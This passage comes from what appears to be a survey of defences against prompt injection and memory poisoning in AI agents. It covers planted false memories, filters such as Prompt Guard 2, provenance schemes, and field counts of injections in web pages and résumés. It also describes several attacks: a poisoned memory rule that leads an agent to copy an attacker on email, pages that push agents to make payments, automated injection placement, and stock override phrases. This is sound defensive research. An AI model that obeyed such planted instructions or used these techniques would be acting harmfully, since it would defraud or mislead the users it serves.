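Unlike a planted instruction, a planted fact, such as a wrong bank account number, does harm without giving the agent a command. The two can overlap. The advertisers' requests reached the assistant as instructions but left a memory that simply claimed a company is trustworthy.

In Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG experiments, planted false claims worked better than planted instructions. Texts that ordered the model to give the false answer succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions in the three sets, while false claims succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91%. Part of the gap arose because the retriever picked the instructions less often. On HotpotQA, where it picked both almost every time, the gap was only six points.

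*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a filter on both kinds of poison. The filter is part of Aegis, an open-source memory system built by Karunanidhi's company, and checks each record before storing it. Fixed rules look for malformed input, secrets such as passwords, and known injection phrases, and a language model then judges the suspect cases. The full filter caught 83% of 250 injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks. The abstract pairs the 83% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a version without the language model. That version caught 62% of the injections. The check for secrets accounted for every injection the fixed rules caught, because the attacks happened to contain strings that looked like credentials.

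Karunanidhi then added 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions, to records of a user's past conversations. They made up 1.2% of the records. One, for example, gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. A language model had written the false memories in a single pass, with no attempt to evade the filter, and the filter refused none of them. The share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

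More training on injections would not have helped, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a false number of playlists from the true one. To reject the false record, a filter would need to have the correct number already or check the record against another source. The experiment used only one memory system, but this argument applies to any filter that judges a record by its text alone.

### The filter runs long before the harm

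A filter that checks records before storage, like one that screens mail on arrival, runs before the user makes the request for which the agent will retrieve them. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of defences for agent memory, notes that such a filter can use only the new record, its source and the current contents of memory. Several records may each look harmless but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.

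The stored record may also differ from the text that the filter checked. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poison that enters memory through what an agent reads, models memory as updated after every session from its previous contents and everything that happened in the session. The update can extract facts, link them or merge them with older records. A false claim may therefore survive in a summary after an operator has deleted the email it came from, which makes memory harder to clean up than an ordinary document database.

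*ZoneClaw* (2026), which proposes dividing an agent's memory into zones, shows how a check made when information is written to memory can fail. A user asks an agent to read the unread email and update its memory file. Along with genuine information, the email contains a false rule, presented as a compliance requirement, about who should receive copies of certain messages. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email a colleague named Sarah without mentioning other recipients. The agent follows the rule in its memory and adds the attacker's address.

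A monitor had checked the rule before it entered memory. It detected the change of recipients but allowed the rule because the compliance explanation seemed plausible. By the time the agent sent the email, the rule looked like one of the user's established procedures.

### Recording where each memory came from

The text of a false record may not show that it is false, so many proposals rely on the record's provenance, or information about where it came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that label each memory with its source, version and time when they store it. With these labels and a log of changes, an operator who discovers a hostile email can look for the memories it affected and restore earlier versions of them.

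*SMSR* (2026), which proposes signing each memory cryptographically, also offers a theoretical argument for provenance. It proves that no fixed filter can guarantee safety if it runs at retrieval and judges only the content of the record and the question. The proof assumes that a fluent text exists close to any question in the vector space, and that the attacker has unlimited resources to find one that passes the filter. It therefore rules out a worst-case guarantee, but does not establish how often a real attacker would succeed.

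A signature only proves who wrote a record. If an attacker takes over a plugin that has permission to write to memory, the false records it writes will carry valid signatures. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested this attack against one defence based on signatures and another that looks for unusual records, and the false records got past both.

Karunanidhi measured what provenance labels can do when they are correct. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. The user's own conversations get a trust value of 0.7, and web pages and other tool outputs get 0. Leaving aside the other terms in the sum, the score is

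score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

where *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the weights. A record from an untrusted source therefore outranks one from the user if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. Aegis shipped with *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, which puts this margin at 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because their wording followed the questions, so they easily cleared it. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, against 30% with no trust term at all, a difference that could well be chance.

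Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. In another test, about a fifth of the records were harmless material from untrusted sources that wasn't needed to answer the questions, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70%. But the new weights kept almost all records from untrusted sources out of the results. When there was no attack and the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%.

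An agent often has good reason to trust outside material, such as an airline's email about a changed departure time. With the stronger weights, that email would rank below older conversations about the trip, and the agent would miss it. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this. Any such scheme also depends on the labels staying correct, and Karunanidhi cites work by Yedidel Louck showing that an attacker can get the agent to summarise outside material, so that a false claim reappears as the agent's own, more trusted note.

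### Comparing sources, and checking more than once

Another proposal is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers, so that one false passage cannot decide the result. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences when nobody is attacking, lists this among the defences that act at retrieval. The method can work if most of the relevant passages are genuine. In the main PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, so the attacker's answer would have won any vote. Chen and colleagues argue that the method can hardly stop AgentPoison, for the same reason.

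Personal memory is an even harder case, because there may be only one genuine record of a fact. Three false memories about the number of playlists would outnumber the one conversation in which the user mentioned it. Comparing sources would help more with public facts, provided the sources are independent and an attacker cannot easily create several.

A filter that checks records when the agent retrieves them, as well as when it stores them, can use the question and the other records, which were not available at storage. An operator can also apply an improved filter to old memories. Running the same text-only filter twice adds little, since it will give an unchanged record the same score both times.

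Some designs in *The Price of Safety* therefore add a check just before a memory affects a decision. For the email to Sarah, the check could compare the recipients with the user's request and ask about the extra address, without judging whether the compliance rule was genuine. A stricter storage policy would be simpler, but it takes away the benefit of memory. For comparison, *MemPoison* includes an extreme version that refuses every update, which prevents the agent from storing poison but also from learning anything.

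## Hidden instructions found on public web pages and in résumés

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, but field studies look for poisoned content that other people have planted. A search of 1.2 billion web pages found instructions aimed at AI systems on about 8 pages per million, and a study of résumés found hidden text in about 1 in 100. Most of the people who planted this text wanted to disrupt AI crawlers, keep them away or promote themselves. Security companies have also found pages with instructions meant to make agents spend money, but they have not confirmed any victims.

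### A search of 1.2 billion web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions, because machine-learning filters would have needed too much computation at this scale.

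The phrases matched 27,860 passages. Many were in tutorials, news stories or source code that only discussed injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar ones as a group. They rejected 57% and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million. The paper's larger total of 15,387 injections includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these for the same phrases, so the extra cases don't measure how common injections are.

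A few sites can change the page count a great deal. One template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18% were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and only 2% were in comments users had left on someone else's page.

About 45% of the Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. Browsers do not display headers, and an agent whose browsing tool passes on only the page's text never receives them. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as an injection. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) applied a narrower definition to 217 million Common Crawl responses and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts.

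A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. It also misses cloaking, in which a site shows an injection only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested for cloaking by fetching the same pages as an ordinary browser and as a visitor that identified itself as an AI agent. On the 10,000 most popular sites, a visitor using ChatGPT's name got the same page 74% of the time, a refusal 21% of the time and a different page 5% of the time. Text written only for agents was rare. This makes it less likely that Common Crawl misses many cloaked injections on popular sites. However, criminals' sites are seldom popular, and a careful criminal could check whether a visitor's network address belongs to an AI company and hide the injection if it doesn't.

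### Pranks, keep-out notices and self-promotion

Khodayari and colleagues grouped all 15,387 injections by meaning and judged the purpose of each group. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% |
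| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

Nearly all of the disruptive injections were instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers. Many seem to come from site owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages, rather than from people trying to attack users. These instructions can still spoil the work of an agent that a user has sent to read the page.

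Google found a similar mixture in a scan published in April 2026. It also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and had people check the results. The scan found pranks (such as telling an assistant to change its tone), helpful requests to add context to a summary, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents out. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

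A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and found that they did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many pages that represents.

The number of serious attacks depends partly on whether researchers classify them by the action requested or by the effect it could have. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the action requested. It therefore gives its highest rating, "critical", to a line telling an AI system to delete its database, even if no agent would obey it. Google considered a similar command unlikely to work. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims Unit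 42 recorded, second to irrelevant output at 28.6%.

Unit 42's cases came from its telemetry, the data its security systems collect. Unit 42 does not report how many pages it examined or how many contained injections, so its percentages describe only the injections it caught. Of these, 37.8% were in plain view, whereas only about one in eight of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected were visible to a person viewing the page.

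Unit 42's own article shows why these counts need human judgement. It begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. That instruction comes from a third party and appears on a page full of injection examples, but it is meant to protect the reader.

### Attempts at payment fraud

Unit 42's twelve published cases include pages written to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another page, which sold "military glasses" through a scam advertisement, contained 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

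*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, released by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns. In one, a website posed as documentation for a software library. Hidden text told agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence, which they could buy by card or cryptocurrency. The attackers had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. In the other campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to recommend the fake site as DeBank's official address.

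Zscaler tested both campaigns on 26 language models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money at risk. Four of the models paid. For the second, it asked the models which sites were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

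Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own sandbox. The attackers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but nothing in Zscaler's article supports this. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

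Both companies sell protection against such pages, and Unit 42 lists four of its employer's products as defences. The pages are real, but these sales give the companies a reason to publish the most alarming cases and rate them as severe. The running-shoe site appears in both reports, so adding their cases together would overstate the number of attackers.

Khodayari and colleagues' categories do not include payment fraud. This could mean that it is very rare, but their method would also tend to miss it, because searches for stock phrases are better at finding crude injections than well-disguised fraud. The fake documentation described by Zscaler, for example, presented the payment as a routine step in fixing an error, and such a page does not need to tell the agent to disregard its instructions.

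### How often models obeyed what was on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found worked. They took 100 different injections, each with its web page, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received the page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's source code), the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of what a browser displays.

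The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so the injected instruction looks like an ordinary part of the page. Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying 8% of the injections in plain text.

The low rate for raw responses is partly misleading. About a quarter of those trials failed with an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

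The test measured only what the models wrote. Many of the injections were silly requests, and the models had no tools that could do harm. Zscaler's agent had a payment tool and was tested on a page designed to make it pay, so its higher failure rate is a better indication of the risk from targeted fraud, though not of the risk from a typical page.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a reason to influence the AI systems that employers use to sort applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They were divided into two sets, one of 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025 and one of 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025.

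The researchers looked for text that software could extract from the file but a person would not see, such as white letters on a white background. Their main detector used fixed rules to find tiny, faint or camouflaged text, then used GPT-5 to classify each passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second.

To check these results, the researchers ran a second detector, which compared images of the pages with the extracted text, and reviewed samples by hand. They estimated that 86% of the main detector's flags were correct, which would lower the two rates to about 1.0% and 0.8%. They also inspected 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their estimate a conservative lower bound. But finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with hidden text in up to about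 3% of the résumés that passed, which is more than the prevalence they measured, so the true figure could be well above 1%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Their hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. In this reference's terms, that is input poisoning but not injection. Once extracted, such text looks like ordinary résumé content, and two general-purpose injection detectors caught only 5% and 7% of a sample of confirmed cases. If we count only résumés with hidden instructions, the rates fall to about 1 in 900 for the first set and 1 in 2,500 for the second.

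According to the abstract, the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but the detailed figures show a less clear trend. In the longer set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in late 2025. The early cases must have targeted older keyword-matching software, since few employers could have been using language models then. In the more recent set, though, the number of manipulated résumés kept growing because the total number of applications grew.

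Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which self-promoting injections improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed when many did. HireEZ, which supplied the data and a co-author, now uses both detectors in its products, so it too has a commercial interest in the problem.

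### The base rates a filter should expect

Only the web and résumé studies give a usable rate.

| Sample | What counted | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, October 2025 | Known injection phrases, including in headers | 8 |
| Web hosts, October 2025 | Known injection phrases, including in headers | 11 |
| Résumés, 2024–2025 | Any manipulative hidden text | 11,900 |
| Résumés, 2024–2025 | Hidden instructions only | about 1,100 |
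| Résumés, 2019–2025 | Any manipulative hidden text | 9,100 |
| Résumés, 2019–2025 | Hidden instructions only | about 400 |

The highest rate is about 1,500 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from counting hidden keywords, but even without them the rate in recent résumés is about 140 times that in web pages. The methods also differ, since the résumé detector looked for any concealed text while the web search found only known phrases. Motives probably matter too, because everyone who submits a résumé wants a favourable decision, while most people who publish web pages have nothing to gain from misleading an AI system.

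An agent's traffic may not resemble either sample. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most popular sites, so an agent that mostly visits those should encounter fewer than 8 per million. One that follows search results may encounter more, because the fraudsters Zscaler studied had manipulated search rankings to attract agents. None of these studies measured workplace email, the route EchoLeak used. An average rate would also be a poor guide to the risk for a company that an attacker has singled out.

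A filter on general web browsing will therefore probably encounter about one injection per 100,000 pages. At that rate, even a very accurate filter would raise mostly false alarms. Explicit attempts to steal data are far rarer. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages and found at most ten that contained one. Judging by the résumé figures, between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 900 documents from people who want something from the reader probably contain hidden instructions. The rate rises to about 1 in 100 if hidden claims are also counted.

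## Prompt Guard 2 and other small text classifiers

An agent may read dozens of emails and web pages in a single task, so a filter that screens all of them has to be fast and cheap to run. It also has to avoid flagging harmless text, because nearly everything the agent reads is harmless. Small text classifiers are easily fast and cheap enough. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in April 2025, checks a passage of nearly 400 words in less than a tenth of a second. Avoiding false alarms is harder, and results for the same classifier vary widely with the text used to test it.

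### How Prompt Guard 2 scores a text

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for the larger one, both start from DeBERTa, a family of encoders that Microsoft had already trained on ordinary text. Like the encoder in a RAG system, DeBERTa turns a passage into numbers and cannot write a reply. A final layer converts these numbers into two probabilities, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the second is the filter's score. (The figure of 86 million leaves out the table of embeddings for the model's many languages, which brings the total to about 300 million.)

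Meta then fine-tuned the encoders on labelled examples. The harmless ones were web text, users' requests and instructions for language models. The hostile ones came from public collections of injections and jailbreaks, from synthetic injections that Meta made itself, and from attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to lower a number called the cross-entropy loss, which for a single passage is

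loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for a hostile passage and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the score. A hostile passage with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

During training, Meta penalizes the model for assigning a large negative "energy" to harmless passages. Energy is calculated from the two raw outputs behind the probabilities, and it is strongly negative when at least one of those outputs is very high. The penalty discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely, which would make it less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

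In the inbox example, if a message scores above the developer's threshold, the software can replace it with a short notice that it has withheld the content, and the agent continues with the rest of the inbox.

Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. Each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A 10,000-token web page makes 20 segments. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless pages of that length.

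Meta tested the models on a private set of English jailbreaks, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless inputs were flagged.

| Model | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first version missed almost four-fifths of the attacks at this threshold, despite a high AUROC of 0.987. The second version's AUROC is only slightly higher, but its detection rate is more than four times as high. Meta attributes the improvement to the new loss. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, suggests the smaller model for English text on limited hardware and recommends fine-tuning on examples from the application the filter will protect.

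### What counts as hostile, and what happens to the task

Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the attempt is dangerous or likely to work. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped this label because it was too broad to be useful. A narrower definition should reduce false alarms, but it excludes an email like EchoLeak's, which read as an ordinary message to an employee. A developer therefore can't use a 97.5% detection rate on jailbreaks to predict how many injections the filter will find in email.

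*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in tests that compare its own defence with Prompt Guard 2. One of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, has two versions of each injection. The basic version contains only the attacker's request, and the "enhanced" version adds a stock phrase telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. On an agent running Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the basic attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%.

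Dhouib and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injections while carrying out tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and chat services. The table gives results for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

| AgentDojo measure | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 39.5% | 16.1% |
| User's tasks completed during attacks | 64.0% | 42.9% |
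| User's tasks completed without attacks | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The filter did no harm when there was no attack, but during attacks the agent finished fewer of the user's tasks than it did with no filter. This is probably because the injection was in an email or file that the agent needed, so blocking it also removed genuine information. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from working could exploit this by planting text that a filter is sure to flag. Removing only the suspect passage would let the agent do more of the task, but a score for a whole segment does not show which sentence raised it.

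Meta's test on AgentDojo was more favourable. At a threshold that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%. A competing classifier from ProtectAI prevented 22.2%. The results from Dhouib and colleagues work out to reductions of 59% on Gemma and 51% on Nemotron, which are lower but still substantial. Both teams used fixed attacks, and Meta warns that attackers may write new ones to get past the filter. A later section covers these attacks.

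### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent service handles a million tool outputs, of which 1,000 are poisoned. That is a rate of 0.1%, close to the rate of hidden instructions in recent résumés. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 of the poisoned outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve of the 10,940 alarms is real.

A second filter with the same detection rate but a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 999 false alarms, so about half of its 1,949 alarms are real. If a person took one minute to check each alarm, the first filter would create 182 hours of work and the second 32 hours.

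In general, if a share *b* of inputs is poisoned, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, this share depends mainly on how *f* compares with *b*. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only 50 true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would remove 8,991 false ones. At the rate of 8 injections per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, only about one in 1,300 alarms from the first filter would be real.

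False alarms also add up within a task. An agent that reads 50 harmless outputs has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the filter's false-positive rate is 1%, and a 5% chance if the rate is 0.1%, again assuming independent errors. If the software silently withholds whatever the filter flags, even a low false-positive rate could spoil a large share of long tasks.

### PromptShield: starting from the false-positive rate

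Classifiers usually come with a default threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a false-positive rate that an operator could accept and finds the threshold that produces it. With 10,000 harmless examples and a target of 0.1%, for instance, the threshold would go between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that the filter flags ten of the examples.

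They also reconsidered which harmless text a filter needs to learn from. A company that sells access to a language model receives messages that people type into a chatbot and requests from applications that combine a developer's prompt with outside text. The chat messages are very unlikely to contain an injection because users seldom attack themselves, but the application requests can contain one. A filter for all of this traffic must avoid flagging the chat messages, which are extremely numerous.

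Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 20,000 examples, about half of them hostile. They tested it on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, using different phrases to link the injections to the surrounding text so that memorising the training phrases would not help. The table compares their detector with the first version of Prompt Guard. The last two columns apply PromptShield's rates to the million tool outputs above.

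| False-positive rate | PromptShield detection rate | Prompt Guard 1 detection rate | PromptShield alarms, true and false | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 12.8% | 948 and 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 12.4% | 878 and 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 9.4% | 653 and 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 475 and 500 | 49% |

The earlier example kept the detection rate at 95% while cutting false positives by a factor of ten. For PromptShield, the same reduction lowered the detection rate from 95% to 65%, so an operator who wants 40% of alarms to be real must let about a third of attacks through.

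At its default threshold, the first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. Meta had reported 71% and 1% in its own evaluation, which again suggests that a classifier's published rates may not carry over to other data. These results do not apply to Prompt Guard 2, which appeared three months after PromptShield.

The detector's advantage came partly from its size and partly from its training data. When Jacob and colleagues trained a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa encoder on the same examples, it caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. This was less than half the large model's rate but twice that of the best existing filter they tested. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, the small model had no usable threshold.

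Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples also raised the large model's detection rate from 28% to 65% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Including chat messages in the training set reduced false alarms on chat, but it lowered detection of injections in application data from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold. A developer who only needs to protect one application might therefore do better with a more specialised filter.

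These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used for the final test, which they acknowledge was a mistake, because an operator does not have future traffic to set thresholds on. The lowest false-alarm rates also depend on very few examples. Even if all 24,000 test inputs had been harmless, a rate of 0.05% would be only 12 false alarms.

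PromptShield also leaves out tool calls, longer conversations and attacks whose wording an algorithm has optimised. Wang and colleagues counted 14 such optimisation methods among 37 papers on attacks, but found that researchers still mostly tested defences against handwritten templates.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

One cause of false alarms is that classifiers learn to associate certain words with attacks. A programmer may ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning in their code, and a filter may flag the question because injections often contain the word "ignore". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this over-defence. They found that ProtectAI's classifier gave that one word most of its attention in such a question and labelled the question an injection. (Their own filter, InjecGuard, later took the name PIGuard.)

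To measure the problem, they built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in separate collections of injections and harmless requests, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real connection with attacks, which left 113 words. GPT-4o-mini used these to write 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one of the words, a third with two and a third with three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand.

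All four open-source classifiers tested, including the first Prompt Guard, wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences. Random guessing would have flagged 50%. The commercial Lakera Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer but missed more of the real attacks in other test sets.

NotInject tests whether a filter relies on vocabulary. It does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use, because every sentence in it contains at least one suspicious word. The result matters most for agents, such as a security team's assistant, whose normal work involves such words.

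PIGuard's remedy begins with a classifier trained in the usual way on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The researchers feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences that use these tokens, which the researchers add to the training data. The method doesn't need a list of suspicious words prepared in advance.

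The resulting filter, PIGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across harmless text, attacks and NotInject. This was 30.8% better than the best open-source competitor and close to GPT-4o, a far larger model. The comparison somewhat favours PIGuard, though. Li and Liu did not train it on NotInject itself, but the same model wrote both the corrective training sentences and the test sentences, using the same prompt and putting one, two or three suspicious words in each. On PromptShield's data, PIGuard was the best of the existing filters but caught only 20.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

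Prompt Guard 2 seems much less likely than its predecessor to flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. *Prompt Guard 2*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, apparently measured on only part of the set. The filter also caught 97.3% of the attacks in a collection from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password.

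On a third dataset, from the company Deepset, the filter had an F1 of only 0.24. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect filter scores 1. If the filter raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.24 would mean it caught about 13% of the attacks. We'd expect this from a filter that looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions. It detects those attacks well and doesn't flag harmless text that uses the same words, but it misses many attacks that are worded differently.

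### Finding injections in whole web pages

NotInject consists of single sentences, while a browser agent reads pages full of menus, buttons and other people's comments. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for attacking web agents that shows how an injection can fit into such a page. The system observes an agent doing an ordinary task and ranks the parts of the page by how much the agent relies on them and how easily an outsider could write there. It then places an injection worded to suit the task in one of those parts, and revises the injection if it fails.

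MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications running in a closed test environment. A filter facing such an attack may have to find one hostile comment on an otherwise genuine page. It cannot simply look for instructions, because the page's own buttons and help text also contain many instructions.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well filters catch injections from the live web. Its collection contains 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of them with injections that a commercial browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers rewrote the rest of each page to remove private information but kept the injection word for word. Each attacked page has a copy without the injection, so a filter cannot score well just by recognising which topics or websites attract attackers.

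The way the researchers gathered the pages provides some evidence about false alarms in real use. The agent's own classifier, a language model, had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched a list of suspicious patterns, then had three other language models vote twice on each page. Only 58,036 pages received the required four votes out of six. Some of these may have come from the pattern list alone, so at most about one in ten of the classifier's flagged pages contained an injection by this standard. Some of the rejected pages may have been genuine attacks, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

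Agents can receive the same page in different forms, such as HTML, Markdown (a simplified text version) and an accessibility tree (a structured list of the page's elements, originally meant for screen readers). The researchers checked that every injection remained in all three. They tested general language models that had only been told how to recognise an injection, and their own BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect injections. They trained BrowseSafe-Guard to classify each page and to score an attacked page higher than its clean copy.

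The table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive figures, which is possible because exactly half of the test pages were attacked.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98%, 1.4% | 94%, 7.4% | 92%, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97%, 14.3% | 97%, 15.1% | 96%, 13.8% |
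| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80%, 4.0% | about 77%, 3.8% | about 77%, 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99%, 25.3% | 98%, 21.0% | 99%, 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98%, 66.9% | 94%, 68.7% | 98%, 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 1.4% | 16%, 6.5% | 14%, 4.7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard made five times as many false alarms on the Markdown versions of pages as on the HTML versions of the same pages. The format also affected which attacks the detectors found. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that tried to change the agent's preferences or role, or that advertised a supposed tool, but by only 4 points for attacks that explicitly told the agent to ignore its instructions. An operator therefore needs to test a filter on the format it will receive.

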